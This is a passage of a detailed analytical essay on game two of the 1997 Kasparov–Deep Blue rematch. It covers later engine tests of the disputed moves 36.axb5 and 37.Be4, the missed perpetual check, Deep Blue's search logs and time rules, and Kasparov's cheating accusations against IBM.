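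Deep Blue also seems to have crashed during the 1997 games. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, an interview about the television drama *Rematch*, the interviewer assumed the show had made up a scene in which the computer crashes mid-game. Kasparov replied, "No, no, it actually happened more than once," and called it one of the biggest challenges of the match.

Kasparov was speaking more than 25 years after the match and had a long-standing grievance against IBM. But he was sitting across the board from the operator and would have noticed a long interruption, and the match rules provided for such breakdowns. His recollection is believable, although he did not identify the games or the moves in his answer.

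According to its designers Hsu and Campbell, Deep Blue finished its turn normally in game one but reported a move it should not have played, so the operator had no obvious sign of a problem until the move appeared. This differs from a crash, in which the program stops and the operators have to restart it. After a restart, the program may lose the results it had stored from earlier searches and settle on a different move without anyone having chosen that move for it.

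## Game two tested with later chess engines

Deep Blue played game two with Hoane's repair in its program. Unless the repair failed, the pawn capture and the bishop move came either from the machine's normal search or from a person. For almost thirty years, chess players have given the same positions to other engines to see whether a normal search produces the same moves.

### How Black came to be shut in

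According to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*, Kasparov decided just before the game to play an unusual line of the Spanish Game that Deep Blue would not have in its opening database. The *Chess* column in The Independent, a British newspaper, interpreted his quiet ninth move, 9...h6, as an attempt to reach a blocked position that a machine would not understand. The columnist thought this was misguided because programs handle locked pawns badly only when nothing is happening, and here there was plenty to do on the queen's side, where the blocked centre made it easier for Deep Blue to concentrate.

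On move 23 Kasparov pushed a pawn to c4, which locked much of the queen's side too. Deep Blue, playing White, could still open the a-file at any time by capturing on b5 with its a4 pawn, and it put both rooks behind that pawn. Joel Benjamin had persuaded the team to reward this arrangement.

By move 36 each player had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns. Black's pawns on a6 and b5 were weak, and his pawn on e5 blocked his bishop on d6. If that pawn advanced to e4, it would open the bishop's diagonal toward the white king.

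Deep Blue had not played perfectly up to this point. *Hi... I'm working on engine research* (FireDragon761138, 2025), the most recent engine check of the game, used an experimental engine that combines the search of Stockfish, the strongest chess program today, with a differently trained neural network. The engine examined only about 10 million positions per move, so small differences in its scores mean little, but some of the swings were large. When Deep Blue moved its queen to f1 on move 28, White's score fell from +1.05 to +0.21, because Kasparov could have counterattacked with 28...a5. He retreated a knight instead, and the score went back above +1. He missed the same pawn push again on move 32. Much of White's advantage therefore came from Kasparov's passive play, before either of the disputed moves.

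### Two pawns or a blockade

The obvious move for White was 36.Qb6, which attacks the pawn on a6 and the bishop on d6 together. John Nunn's 1997 notes, which Albert Silver reprints, call it wrong and give this line:

1. Black defends the bishop with 36...Rd8. Moving it back to c7 would lose to a queen check on e6.
2. White captures a pawn on b5. Black's other rook goes to b8 and attacks the white queen, which takes a second pawn on a6.
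3. Black pushes his pawn to e4. He is two pawns down, but his queen can now come to e5, in line with the bishop and the white king, and the e-pawn may go on to e3.

Nunn thought taking the pawns gave Black considerable counterplay. Fritz and another commercial engine, Hiarcs, immediately chose to take them, and he wondered whether Deep Blue had declined them because of very deep analysis or some subtle programming. Silver points out that strong players, including Kasparov, used to exploit programs' tendency to take pawns by leaving a "poisoned" one for them to capture.

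Deep Blue played 36.axb5 axb5 37.Be4, which won nothing immediately. 36.axb5 opened the a-file for the rooks, and 37.Be4, which Nunn called "cruel", stopped the e-pawn. Kasparov then exchanged a pair of rooks with 37...Rxa2 38.Qxa2, and Nunn considered Black lost from that point. The black bishop had to stay on d6 to hold up White's d-pawn, but Black could not keep it there and also defend b5. White had plenty of time to bring the queen and rook in along the a-file.

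The Independent's columnist was less impressed by the choice, judging that White also had a big advantage after 36.Qb6. The columnist wrote that Deep Blue's line "has the effect of demoralising its opponent". Analysis by later engines supports Nunn on the danger of taking both pawns, but mostly supports the columnist on 36.Qb6.

### The tests of the pawn capture

Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, gave the position before move 36 to two strong commercial programs. Fritz 9 searched for 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 for 47. Both chose 36.Qb6, Fritz with a score of +1.04 and Shredder with +0.52. Shredder ranked 36.axb5 second and Fritz ranked it fourth.

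Mader chose these times to make the comparison fair. Deep Blue had spent almost seven minutes on the move, which at 130 million positions per second comes to about 55 billion. Fritz examined about 75 billion and Shredder about 66 billion. Mader assumed that programs written in 2006 also searched more cleverly and evaluated positions better than Deep Blue, and found it odd that they did not choose the same move.

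This is probably the best evidence for suspicion from engine tests, but Mader's own printouts weaken it. In them, both programs' scores for 36.Qb6 fell as they searched deeper. Fritz gave White +2.00 after 37 seconds and +1.04 after two hours. Shredder's score was +1.39 after ten minutes and later fell to +0.52.

The programs' predicted play also changed. After 25 minutes, Fritz's main line had White taking the second pawn and Black answering with ...e4, as in Nunn's line. After 41 minutes, it had the white queen returning to f2 without taking that pawn and the bishop going to e4. This would put every white piece where Deep Blue had it after 37.Be4, though by a different route. Shredder also dropped the second pawn capture from its main line, but only in its last iteration.

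Later programs found 36.axb5 more easily. In the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, Dann Corbit reported a run in which an unnamed engine chose the move at +0.80 after about 6.4 billion positions. Silver reported in 2015 that the leading engines of the time, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, all chose it. Komodo took two minutes and 15 seconds on an ordinary computer and evaluated the position at +0.84 for White. It had examined 686 million positions, little more than 1% of Mader's estimate for Deep Blue, and its predicted continuation included 37.Be4.

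Komodo also showed that the queen move was better than Nunn had thought. After 36.Qb6 Rd8, White can play 37.Be4 at once, and Komodo's main line from there ends at +0.97. Even if White first takes on b5, as in Nunn's notes, the queen can then offer an exchange from c6, which Komodo scored at +1.82. The mistake in Nunn's line is taking the second pawn, on a6. Silver concluded that the order of the moves did not matter much as long as White prevented ...e4.

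The experimental engine from 2025 rated 36.Qb6 slightly above 36.axb5, at +1.14 against +0.94. An engine can easily choose either of two moves this close, so the higher scores Fritz and Shredder gave 36.Qb6 are weak evidence that a machine could not have chosen 36.axb5.

### The tests of the bishop move

The bishop move, 37.Be4, is a harder test because it was better than the alternatives by a wider margin. After the pawn exchange, White could again attack with the queen, this time with 37.Qb6. In December 2021, Jouni Uski posted a Stockfish 14.1 analysis that scored 37.Be4 at +2.28 and 37.Qb6 at only +0.64. The next two moves on its list, an exchange of rooks and a quiet queen move, scored 0.00.

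The ending that can follow the queen move on move 37 could also lead a program to choose it. Corbit had followed a line in which the players exchange all the rooks and then the queens, leaving each side with a bishop and pawns. Rybka 3, a leading engine of the late 2000s, analyzed that ending for 50 hours and put White 3.5 pawns ahead. But in Stockfish's line, Black avoids the ending by moving his queen to f8 before any second exchange of rooks, and White's advantage stays small.

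Two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that no other program in the world could correctly evaluate the consequences of Deep Blue's choice. A forum member who posts as dkl later tested this claim on programs from that period. He ran Rebel 8.0, a commercial program released in 1996, for an hour on software that imitates an old PC, and it chose 37.Be4. Fritz 5.32 did not find the move. dkl suspected that Kasparov's view of computer chess came from Fritz, which had a reputation for grabbing pawns.

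The test's weakness, as dkl acknowledged, is that an hour on the imitation PC might correspond to one hour on a real machine from 1996, or to a hundred. Even so, the test shows that a program on sale before the match contained enough chess knowledge to choose the bishop move. Deep Blue was far faster than any PC of the time, so it may have found the move in minutes even though an ordinary program needed a long search.

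Kasparov later accepted much of this. In his 2017 memoir *Deep Thinking*, quoted in Leto's *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, he wrote that within five years commercial engines could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves. Mader's test suggests that he slightly overstated this for 36.axb5, which two major programs still rejected nine years after the match. Kasparov added that in less than ten seconds the engine on his laptop rated 37.Be4 slightly above the queen move he had expected. Stockfish 14.1 also rated 37.Be4 higher, by a much wider margin.

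| Position | Program | Size of search | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before move 36 | Fritz 9 | 21 hours, 75 billion positions | 36.Qb6, +1.04 | Mader |
| Before move 36 | Deep Shredder 9 | 47 hours, 66 billion positions | 36.Qb6, +0.52 | Mader |
| Before move 36 | Not named | 6.4 billion positions | 36.axb5, +0.80 | Corbit |
| Before move 36 | Komodo 8 | 2 min 15 s, 0.7 billion positions | 36.axb5, +0.84 | Silver |
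| Before move 36 | Experimental engine | about 10 million positions | 36.Qb6, +1.14; 36.axb5, +0.94 | FireDragon761138 |
| Before move 37 | Rebel 8.0 | 1 hour on an imitation PC | 37.Be4 | dkl |
| Before move 37 | Fritz 5.32 | not stated | did not find 37.Be4 | dkl |
| Before move 37 | Stockfish 14.1 | not stated | 37.Be4, +2.28; 37.Qb6, +0.64 | Uski |
| Before move 37 | Experimental engine | about 10 million positions | 37.Be4, +1.29 | FireDragon761138 |

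Different engines do not score positions on exactly the same scale, so the numbers are most useful for comparing moves within one row. The experimental engine's scores also suggest that the bishop move was not decisive by itself. White's score was +2.15 after Kasparov's actual reply, 37...Rxa2, but would have been +1.18 after 37...Bc7. In his memoir, Kasparov wrote that with a better defence the game would have counted as very impressive for a machine "but nothing more".

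### Could a computer of the 1990s play like this?

Most of these tests used programs or hardware that did not exist in 1997. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, tested a modern engine on hardware of the period by adapting Stockfish to run on a PC with 64 megabytes of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor that went on sale in November 1995. Carlini measured its rating at 3180, give or take 80 points, at 30 seconds per move, and estimated about 3300 at tournament speed based on how the rating rose with thinking time. Carlini put Kasparov's rating at just under 2800.

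Carlini also matched the modern program on the old PC against a 1996 version of Hyatt's program Crafty on a modern processor. In 100 games, the modern program won 78, drew 17 and lost five.

The experiment did not include any position from game two, and nobody in 1997 had Stockfish's methods or its neural network. But the experiment does rule out the argument that computers of the period were too slow to play such chess. Deep Blue had far more computing power than Carlini's PC, though much cruder software. The Rebel test is more direct evidence of whether that software was good enough for these two moves.

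### A king move and a rook move

After the bishop move, Deep Blue steadily brought its queen and rook into Kasparov's position. On move 43 Kasparov gave check from b6, "almost out of spite", as he later put it. Deep Blue moved its king towards the centre with 44.Kf1 instead of into the corner. Kasparov played 44...Rb8 and resigned after Deep Blue attacked his queen with 45.Ra6.

Kasparov had two ways to meet the attack. He could exchange queens, but Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, explains that this was hopeless because after 45...Qxc6 46.dxc6, White has a far-advanced pawn on c6 and the bishop on e4 can reach d5 with check. He could also move his queen away and let White take the bishop on d6. He considered giving up the bishop for a few checks but dismissed the idea. According to his memoir, he thought it inconceivable that Deep Blue would let its king be chased into a draw after passing up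 simple ways to keep it safe.

The draw begins with exactly the queen move he rejected:

1. Black plays 45...Qe3, which attacks the white bishop on e4.
2. White takes the other bishop with 46.Qxd6, and Black plays 46...Re8. This takes the rook out of the white queen's reach and defends the pawn on e5. White is now a bishop ahead.
3. If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, the black queen checks on c1, d2, c1 again and f4, and the white king cannot escape.
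4. If White plays 47.h4, taking the bishop loses to 48.Ra7+ Kf8 49.Qd7. Black plays 47...h5 instead.

Hartston explains that the last move, though seemingly irrelevant, prepares a queen check on g4 many moves later. White's pawn stopped guarding that square when it moved from h3 to h4, and Black's pawn on h5 now protects a queen there.

Hyatt was among the people who worked this out, and he describes the night after the game in a reply to induktio in *Deep Blue Game 2*. He and Bruce Moreland, another chess programmer, used an unknown number of computer hours, with help from several grandmasters. Hyatt writes that programs of the time could not find the idea.

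### Is it really a draw?

White has a better try than 47.Bf3 or 47.h4 in 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6. If Black takes the bishop with 48...Qxe4, White pushes the d-pawn to d6, attacking the rook and opening the white queen's line to the black queen. In 2007, online analysts concluded that White was still winning after 49...Qd3+ 50.Kg1 Re8 51.Ra1, because Black had no perpetual check. Wikipedia repeated the claim for a time, along with the statement that Deep Blue had made no apparent mistake.

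Black can improve on this. In a 2017 forum thread, MikeGL reported that Stockfish 8 and several programs derived from it found 49...Qb1+ followed by a queen capture on f5, which they scored 0.00. Another member, collecting earlier analysis, wrote that 51...h5 draws even in the 2007 line. Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, also judged the final position a draw.

Other results are less clear. After about 33 hours of analysis, Crafty 23.4 still gave White +1.21 in the position just after the pawn move to d6. The experimental engine from 2025 gave +0.84 after 45.Ra6, and its main line led to a rook ending with an extra pawn for White. Tsvetkov, a strong amateur, insisted in the 2017 thread that White won in every line. Others replied with drawing moves, and in one of his disputed rook endings an engine still gave 0.00 at a depth of 58 plies.

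Part of the disagreement is about what a score of zero means. Uri Blass argued that some programs might show it because the material was equal, without having found a forced draw. That is a fair objection to the earliest computer results. For the same reason, a program can show White slightly ahead in a position that White cannot win. On balance the case for a draw is very strong, since people have looked for a White win for decades without finding one. But nobody has proved it, because the position has 20 pieces, far too many for the databases that solve endings exactly.

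White should have exchanged queens with 45.Qxb6 or given check with 45.Qd7+. The experimental engine scored the exchange at +2.69, so by its evaluation the rook move reduced White's advantage by almost two pawns. The king move before that was a smaller error. The engine scored 44.Kf1 at +3.09, only 0.39 below 44.Kh2 at +3.48, which suggests that Deep Blue was still winning comfortably until it moved the rook.

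Schröder preferred the check, and Soares explored it with another forum member in *Deep Blue blunder*. In one of their main lines, Rybka 3 put White about 2.1 pawns ahead after five hours, but neither could show a clear win. The two sides' bishops moved on squares of opposite colours, which often lets a defender draw an ending even when one or two pawns down.

### Why Deep Blue did not see the draw

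Even the shortest drawing line, in which White replies 47.Bf3, ran just beyond Deep Blue's average basic search depth of about 12 plies. If 45.Ra6 is counted as the first ply, the black queen starts checking on the sixth and the position repeats on the 14th.

Deep Blue's search extensions let it look much further along a series of forced moves, so Kasparov was right to expect a computer to be good at finding long runs of checks. This line was harder because, before the checks begin, Black has to let White take a bishop and find 45...Qe3 and 46...Re8, neither of which gives check. After 47.h4, Black also needs a quiet pawn move. Deep Blue had to examine all of White's reasonable replies, because the line was a draw only if Black had an answer to each of them. If the search stopped before the checks began to repeat, White appeared to have won a bishop.

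Two days after game two, while game three was in progress, C. J. Tan announced on stage that the team had given 45...Qe3 to Deep Blue. Hartston reports that the machine took several minutes and evaluated the position as a draw. This fits the same explanation, because with the queen move already on the board, Deep Blue began its search two plies further along than when it chose 45.Ra6, and it was not limited by a game clock.

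The IBM team's announcement gives no score or line of play, so it is limited evidence about the chess. It is more interesting as evidence about the machine, because Tan was in effect admitting that Deep Blue had made a serious error. The error does not imply a bug, because a correctly working program with a limited search could play 45.Ra6.

### What a matching move can prove

Before these tests, the suspicion against IBM rested largely on the belief that no machine would have played 36.axb5 and 37.Be4. The Komodo and Stockfish results show that ordinary searches find both moves, and Rebel's choice of 37.Be4 suggests that a program from 1996 could find at least one of them. The moves can therefore be explained without human help or a bug.

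The kind of bug that Hsu and Campbell describe in game one would be a poor explanation for Deep Blue's 36th and 37th moves in game two. White had 33 legal choices for the first of these moves and 37 for the second. If a fault had made Deep Blue choose both at random, with every legal move equally likely, it would have played this pair about once in 1,200 attempts. Engine analysis of game one is consistent with the designers' claim that the bug occurred when the game was already lost. Uski lists three errors by Deep Blue in that game, the last on move 36, and the rook move is not among them.

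Agreement with later engines is much weaker evidence that Deep Blue found the moves by itself. A grandmaster looking for the best move might also have chosen 37.Be4, so a strong move is consistent with Deep Blue playing alone or with human help. The missed draw does not distinguish these possibilities very well either, since Kasparov, the world champion, also overlooked it.

No one can rerun the original test. Komodo and Stockfish evaluate positions differently from Deep Blue, whose behaviour depended on its chips, on weights that the team kept adjusting and on timing that varied from one run to the next. Establishing how it came to play these moves on May 4 requires examining what it recorded while choosing them.

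## What the machine's logs show

Deep Blue printed a log as it searched. For each stage, the log lists the top-rated moves, their scores, the predicted line of play and the time used. A genuine log from May 4 would be better evidence about the pawn capture and the bishop move than any later engine test, because Deep Blue produced it while choosing those moves. But IBM controlled the logs and took years to publish them.

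### From sealed printouts to a website

Kasparov was annoyed all week that he could not see the printouts during the match, according to *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, Fine's report for MSNBC. After he said there was something "very human" about the machine's strategy, IBM's programmers agreed to seal each day's printouts but did not promise to show them to him later. Kasparov also insisted that an independent arbiter look at the log.

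IBM had a good reason to refuse Kasparov the logs during the match. They record how Deep Blue scored positions and which replies it expected, and he could have used that to prepare for the next game. Sealing the printouts kept that information from him. It would also have guarded against later editing if someone outside IBM kept the copies, but Fine does not say who kept them. Since the agreement followed Kasparov's complaints about game two, IBM must have held that game's log unsealed for at least a short time.

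Joel Benjamin, the team's grandmaster, wrote in 2015, in comments under Silver's article on the pawn capture, that IBM gave him copies of the logs in 1997 and that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. He said Kasparov never denied having seen them, but "coyly remarked" that IBM must show them to the world. If that is right, Kasparov's later complaint was about publication. Benjamin does not say how much Kasparov saw or how long he had to study it. A quick look would not have told him much; Benjamin told the other commenters that none of them would understand the logs.

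IBM eventually put the logs on its website. Mader, who read them there, wrote in 2006 that they appeared roughly three years after IBM dismantled the machine. Mader also says IBM dismantled it immediately after the match, which would put publication around 2000. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a forum post from June 10, 2003, titled "Deep Blue game log - game #2", so the log of that game was probably circulating by then.

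Mader found the delay suspicious. Benjamin agreed that IBM had been slow but blamed indifference, since "nobody cared other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists." That explanation is plausible for the period after IBM had finished with chess, but less convincing for the months just after the match, when Kasparov was publicly questioning the company's honesty.

Some people remained confused about the logs after IBM published them. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2015), a series comparing Deep Blue's play with a modern engine's, linked to the logs on IBM's site and printed extracts. A month later, in February 2015, one commenter under Silver's article wrote that IBM had promised Kasparov the logs and then destroyed them, and another asked why IBM had never released them.

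### How to read an entry

One of those extracts covers Deep Blue's 11th move in game five, when it was playing Black and pushed a pawn two squares with 11...h5. Silver writes that Kasparov was outraged by this move too and took it as evidence of human help. The entry, put into ordinary notation, looks like this:

| Iteration | Moves that took the lead, with scores | Time when it ended |
|---|---|---|
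| 7 | Castling (+10), then h5 (+18) | 1 s |
| 8 | h5 (−2), then castling (0) | 11 s |
| 9 | Castling (−3) | 39 s |
| 10 | Castling (−15), then h5 (−5) | 151 s |
| 11 | Unfinished, with h5 still in the lead (−5) | 178 s |

The scores are in hundredths of a pawn and are given from Deep Blue's side, not White's, so −5 means Deep Blue evaluated its position as very slightly worse. In these extracts, a move gets a score only when it becomes the best found so far. For the other moves, the program printed a row of hash marks, apparently to show its progress through the list of moves. It printed the principal variation below each iteration.

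Kasparov was in check before this move. Deep Blue predicted that he would block with a knight and began searching for its reply before he had moved. He played the knight move during the ninth iteration, when castling was still Deep Blue's top-rated move. One ply deeper, the score for castling fell to −15 and the pawn move 11...h5 overtook it. Deep Blue began another iteration, ran out of time and played 11...h5.

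The entry also contains the figure "153 sec", probably the normal time target, next to a line number from the program's source code. If the 153 seconds started when Kasparov moved, and the search stopped at 178 seconds, he must have moved at about 25 seconds. That fits, because the ninth iteration ran from 11 to 39 seconds.

The times in the log appear to include thinking that Deep Blue did on Kasparov's clock, which can badly mislead a reader. Later in the same game, Deep Blue spent at least 488 seconds on Kasparov's clock preparing an answer to castling, but Kasparov moved a bishop instead.

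The last line of an entry gives the move played, the number of moves left before the time control and the time remaining. After 11...h5, Deep Blue had 29 moves to make in 101 minutes and 33 seconds.

If the entry is genuine, Deep Blue switched from castling to the pawn move because a deeper search gave castling a lower score, which is an ordinary explanation for a move that Kasparov attributed to a person. The entry doesn't show why the pawn move scored well. A log contains no breakdown of the evaluation and none of the lines the program rejected, and Benjamin thought that only some of it was useful even to programmers. In *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, a post on a computer chess forum, sje listed "decently designed log files" among the things IBM could have done better.

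Another of Silver's extracts covers move 29 of the same game, where four different moves took the lead at some point during three iterations. Time ran out partway through the third, just after 29...Qg6, an offer to exchange queens, had regained the lead with a score of +16. Deep Blue played 29...Qg6, which Silver calls the turning point of the game, a serious mistake that led to a losing position. The entry shows no sign of a malfunction, so a late switch to a bad move in an unfinished iteration could be normal behaviour for Deep Blue.

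### Where the long think fell

Accounts of game two agree that Deep Blue thought unusually long around the disputed moves, but they disagree about which move took so long. Schaeffer and Plaat, who attended the match, write that the machine spent roughly 15 minutes on the bishop move, 37.Be4, instead of its usual three. They report that its principal variation changed many times and that its original choice, the queen move to b6, failed low. Mader reads the logs as showing almost seven minutes on the previous move, the pawn capture 36.axb5, but adds "if I understand them".

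Both accounts could be right, since they concern different moves. Queen to b6 was possible on each turn, so the detail about it failing low does not identify the move either. Thinking on Kasparov's clock probably did not inflate the figures much, because his previous move was a recapture in both cases, and players usually make those quickly.

The clock times can be used for a rough check, with the normal and panic targets that Campbell and colleagues describe. If Deep Blue stopped at its normal target on moves 11 and 29 of game five, the entries for both moves imply that it held back a reserve of about 27½ minutes. After move 29 it had 63 minutes and 16 seconds left, and it had been using about two minutes and 44 seconds per move since move 18. At that pace, it would have had about 47 minutes left before move 36.

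| | Before move 36 | Before move 37, after a seven-minute think |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | 47 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Moves to make by move 40 | 5 | 4 |
| Normal target | just under 4 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Panic target | nearly 16 minutes | about 13 minutes |

These figures come from game five, and Deep Blue may have had more or less time at the same stage of game two. Still, they suggest that seven minutes on the pawn capture was much longer than the normal target but well within the panic target. A fall in the queen move's score, like the one Mader later saw in Fritz, would have been enough to trigger panic time.

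Fifteen minutes on the bishop move is less plausible, because Deep Blue would have needed at least 45 minutes on its clock after spending seven on the pawn capture. This is possible if it had played the opening quickly, and the designers say that the program used all of its panic time once during the match. But Schaeffer and Plaat may also have attributed the long think on the pawn capture to the more famous bishop move that followed, or added the two times together.

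The seven-minute thinking time for 36.axb5 is better supported than the 15 minutes for 37.Be4, because Mader took it from the log of that move. The 15-minute figure is rounded and comes from two spectators, who do not say how they learned what was happening inside the search. They were well placed to notice a long pause, though, because one of the auditorium screens regularly showed the chess clock.

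A long pause doesn't show whether the machine or a person was thinking, because people conferring about a move would also take several minutes. Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation depends on what the machine was calculating during that time, so the scores and expected lines in the log matter more than the length of the pause.

### The missed draw

Kasparov was suspicious partly because he could not understand how a machine that found the bishop move could then allow a perpetual check.

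Benjamin says that every move appears in the logs as the principal variation, which would include the two moves that allowed the draw, 44.Kf1 and 45.Ra6. If he is right, the program chose them by itself, and no one needs to explain why a grandmaster would have helped Deep Blue find 37.Be4 and then let it spoil the win. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the contrast by saying that the program could search deep enough to see the consequences of the bishop move but not quite deep enough to see the perpetual check.

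An entry for 45.Ra6 could give this explanation only limited support. Because a log prints just one expected line per iteration, it would show how Deep Blue evaluated Kasparov's drawing move, 45...Qe3, only if that line included the move. If the line showed an exchange of queens instead, the log would contain nothing from the analysis of 45...Qe3 except its effect on the score for the whole position. A high score would mean that Deep Blue evaluated its position as winning against every defence, but it wouldn't show where the program's calculation of the draw stopped.

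### The rook move

The game-one log entry for 44...Rd1 should be the most direct evidence of the bug, since Hsu says Deep Blue had intended to give check with 44...Rf5+. The entry could take three forms, each with a different meaning.

1. The check is the last principal variation, and the rook move appears only as the move played. This would be clear evidence of a fault in reading out the choice.
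2. The check leads in the last finished iteration, and then the rook move appears as the program's choice when time runs out, although the search never gave it a better score. This would also indicate a fault, and it would match Campbell's description of a switch at the last second.
3. The rook move takes the lead with a higher score, as 29...Qg6 did in game five. The entry would then look like an ordinary late change of mind. There might still be a bug behind it, if the score was wrong, but the log would not reveal it.

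If Benjamin's statement applies to this move as well as to the moves in game two that he was defending, it rules out the first possibility. It does not help decide between the other two, as the entry for 11...h5 shows. When Deep Blue ran out of time on that move, the log printed its chosen move once more, alone, with no expected continuation. If a bug had changed the stored choice just before that final line, the rook move would have appeared in the same place. A reader could then truthfully call the rook move the principal variation, even though the search had never ranked it first.

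Benjamin's account also implies that the entry exists, since he refers to every move. But his comments on the logs leave the rook move ambiguous, and he mentions neither the bug nor a switch to a move the program had not searched. The case for the bug still depends mainly on Hsu and Campbell.

### Could IBM have edited the logs?

Deep_Port, the most persistent critic in the comments under Silver's article, countered Benjamin by saying that IBM could have added the moves to the logs before printing them. Deep_Port argued that the only proof would have been a demonstration in which Deep Blue found the moves again under the same settings.

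IBM certainly could have done this. The logs are plain text, and changing a few lines would be enough to make a different move look like the machine's own choice. It would not have been hard to make the new lines convincing either. IBM had strong players on the team and, for a while, the machine itself. The engineers could have run the position repeatedly until small differences in timing produced the desired move, and then kept that log. (This last method would work only if Deep Blue was able to find the move, which is the very thing the critics doubt.)

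There is some evidence that IBM did not edit the logs. Benjamin says he had copies in 1997. If he did, any changes IBM made after that risked a mismatch between his copies and the published logs. Schaeffer and Plaat also described the failure of the queen move in 1997, long before the logs appeared on the website. Neither point is fully independent of IBM, because Benjamin worked for the Deep Blue team and Schaeffer and Plaat may have heard the story from it. But together they make it unlikely that IBM invented the explanation around 2000.

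The details are also consistent. The reserve of 27½ minutes is almost the same when calculated from two entries 18 moves apart, and the time of Kasparov's knight move falls within the right iteration. Someone inventing entries from scratch would have had to make these details consistent. However, these entries come from game five, and someone who altered only the moves and scores in a real entry could have left the times unchanged.

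Deep_Port points to the opportunity and the motive, including IBM's share price, but not to any line in the logs that looks false. The logs are probably genuine, but that conclusion relies on trusting the people who kept them, which Kasparov was unwilling to do.

Even a genuine log would not rule out every kind of human intervention. Another commenter, Frits Fritschy, who thought IBM probably had not cheated, pointed out that a strong player would not have needed to find a move unaided. Someone watching the screen could see which moves the program was considering and steer it towards one of them, most simply by stopping the search while that move was ranked first.

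| What might have happened | What a genuine log would show |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced the machine's move | A move on the board that differs from the program's final choice |
| Someone stopped the search at a chosen moment | The move as the principal variation, but possibly an odd stopping time |
| The team adjusted the program between games, as the rules allowed | Different scores, but no sign of interference during the game |
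| A bug gave a line the wrong score | An apparently normal choice |

Benjamin's statement about principal variations addresses only the accusation that someone replaced a move. Checking whether someone stopped the search early or late requires comparing the stopping time with the program's time rules. For the pawn capture, that means looking for a fall in the queen move's score large enough for those rules to allow a search of nearly seven minutes.

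### Outside custody and a rerun

Both sides could easily have avoided most of this argument by having a neutral person copy the log at the end of each game. Nobody could later have accused IBM of editing it. The ACM appeals board was already at the match and would have been an obvious choice. It could have kept the copies sealed until the last game, so that Kasparov learned nothing useful in the meantime. On the evening of May 4, he had not yet made his public accusation, and nobody outside IBM could have known which lines would matter.

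The forum member sje, who was sure there had been no cheating, suggested showing the log live on a web page or at least on monitors for observers at the match. This would have been stronger protection than a sealed copy, because an observer could have watched the queen move lose its lead and seen the search stop. That would have made it much harder to interfere with the timing unnoticed. A public display would have helped Kasparov's advisers prepare, so the organisers would have had to limit it to neutral observers or delay it until the game was over.

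Keeping the machine, another of sje's suggestions, would have allowed a rerun. If Deep Blue had chosen 36.axb5 and 37.Be4 again in front of witnesses, with the program and weights it used on May 4, there would have been little reason to suspect human help with those moves. A failure to repeat them would have been harder to interpret, because the choice could vary with timing and the original search could build on stored results from earlier moves. A fair test would have replayed several moves leading up to the position, more than once, with the original clock times.

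Such a test was practical during the match. The team ran Kasparov's missed drawing move on Deep Blue within two days of game two, and it could also have set up the positions before moves 36 and 37 with a member of the appeals board watching. Benjamin answered such demands by asking why IBM should "have to prove a negative". But a rerun would have tested the positive claim that Deep Blue could find these two moves. Nobody could test that claim directly after IBM took the machine apart.

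## Kasparov's suspicions and IBM's replies

Kasparov voiced his suspicion two days after game two, before he had seen any of Deep Blue's logs. He had no witnesses or documents, and based his suspicion on the moves and his knowledge of how computers play. He has put his case much more strongly at some times than at others.

### The accusation during the match

After game three, on May 6, Kasparov came down to the auditorium to answer questions and talked mostly about game two. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he kept repeating that he "knew" how computers played chess. He said that only the world's top players could have found the bishop move, 37.Be4, and he could not understand how a machine that found it had then missed an easy draw.

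Chabris reports that Kasparov, when asked about human intervention, mentioned the "hand of God". The footballer Diego Maradona had used that phrase about a goal he scored with his hand against England at the 1986 World Cup. The comparison let Kasparov hint at cheating without saying who had cheated.

Newspapers covered the hint at length the next day. Kasparov was quieter after games four and five, and conceded that Deep Blue had played well to draw the fifth. At the press conference after he lost game six, he again suggested that IBM had cheated in game two. Noden (1997) reports in *Sports Illustrated* that he also said his biggest mistake had been to accept IBM's conditions, including games on consecutive days and no access to the log. He wanted Deep Blue to enter ordinary competitions, where he promised to "tear it to pieces".

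Kasparov claimed both that Deep Blue had played one game too well for a computer and that it would collapse under normal scrutiny. Both claims could be true if a person had supplied its best moves, or if the machine was much better at some kinds of position than at others.

### Praise in May, a "scam" in August

In his essay for *Time* two weeks later, Kasparov treated the bishop move as the machine's own. He called game two the decisive game of the match and said it had left a scar in his memory that spoiled his concentration afterwards. But he credited Deep Blue with "a very human sense of danger" and thought its choice might mark a revolution in computer science. His complaints were about the hostile atmosphere, the missing printouts and IBM's control of the event, and he blamed himself for agreeing to the conditions.

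Taken literally, Kasparov's words withdraw the accusation, but he also asked IBM for a rematch in the same essay, which gave him a reason to be polite.

Kasparov's doubts soon returned. Coleman (1997) reports in *A LETTER FROM GARY KASPAROV* that in June his website sent its registered users a message in which he asked how a machine that could see 20 plies ahead could miss a perpetual check. On August 14, the Croatian news agency Hina reported, he called the match a scam at a two-hour press conference in the resort of Makarska. He said that four grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, Joel Benjamin, Nick de Firmian and John Fedorowicz, had interfered, and he used a demonstration board to show how he claimed to have been cheated.

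These were the four grandmasters who had compiled Deep Blue's opening book, so Kasparov was naming IBM's known chess advisers. Hina's report mentions no evidence that any of them had interfered with a move. As further signs of interference, Kasparov said that the machine's logic seemed to change every now and then and that it sometimes took 13 minutes over a move instead of the usual three.

Both signs are weak evidence, because the rules allowed IBM to change the program between games, and 13 minutes was about the longest that Deep Blue's own time rules would have allowed before the bishop move.

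In the 2024 interview *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, Kasparov said that Deep Blue spent 14 minutes on the bishop move, close to the 15 that Schaeffer and Plaat reported. He had been sitting next to the clock. It now seems more likely that the bishop move did take that long, in addition to the seven minutes on the pawn capture, and that this was the only time in the match that the program used all of its panic time.

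### The argument from uneven play

Kasparov's main argument can be set out in three steps:

1. To choose 37.Be4, a player must foresee Black's counterplay and pass up material to prevent it.
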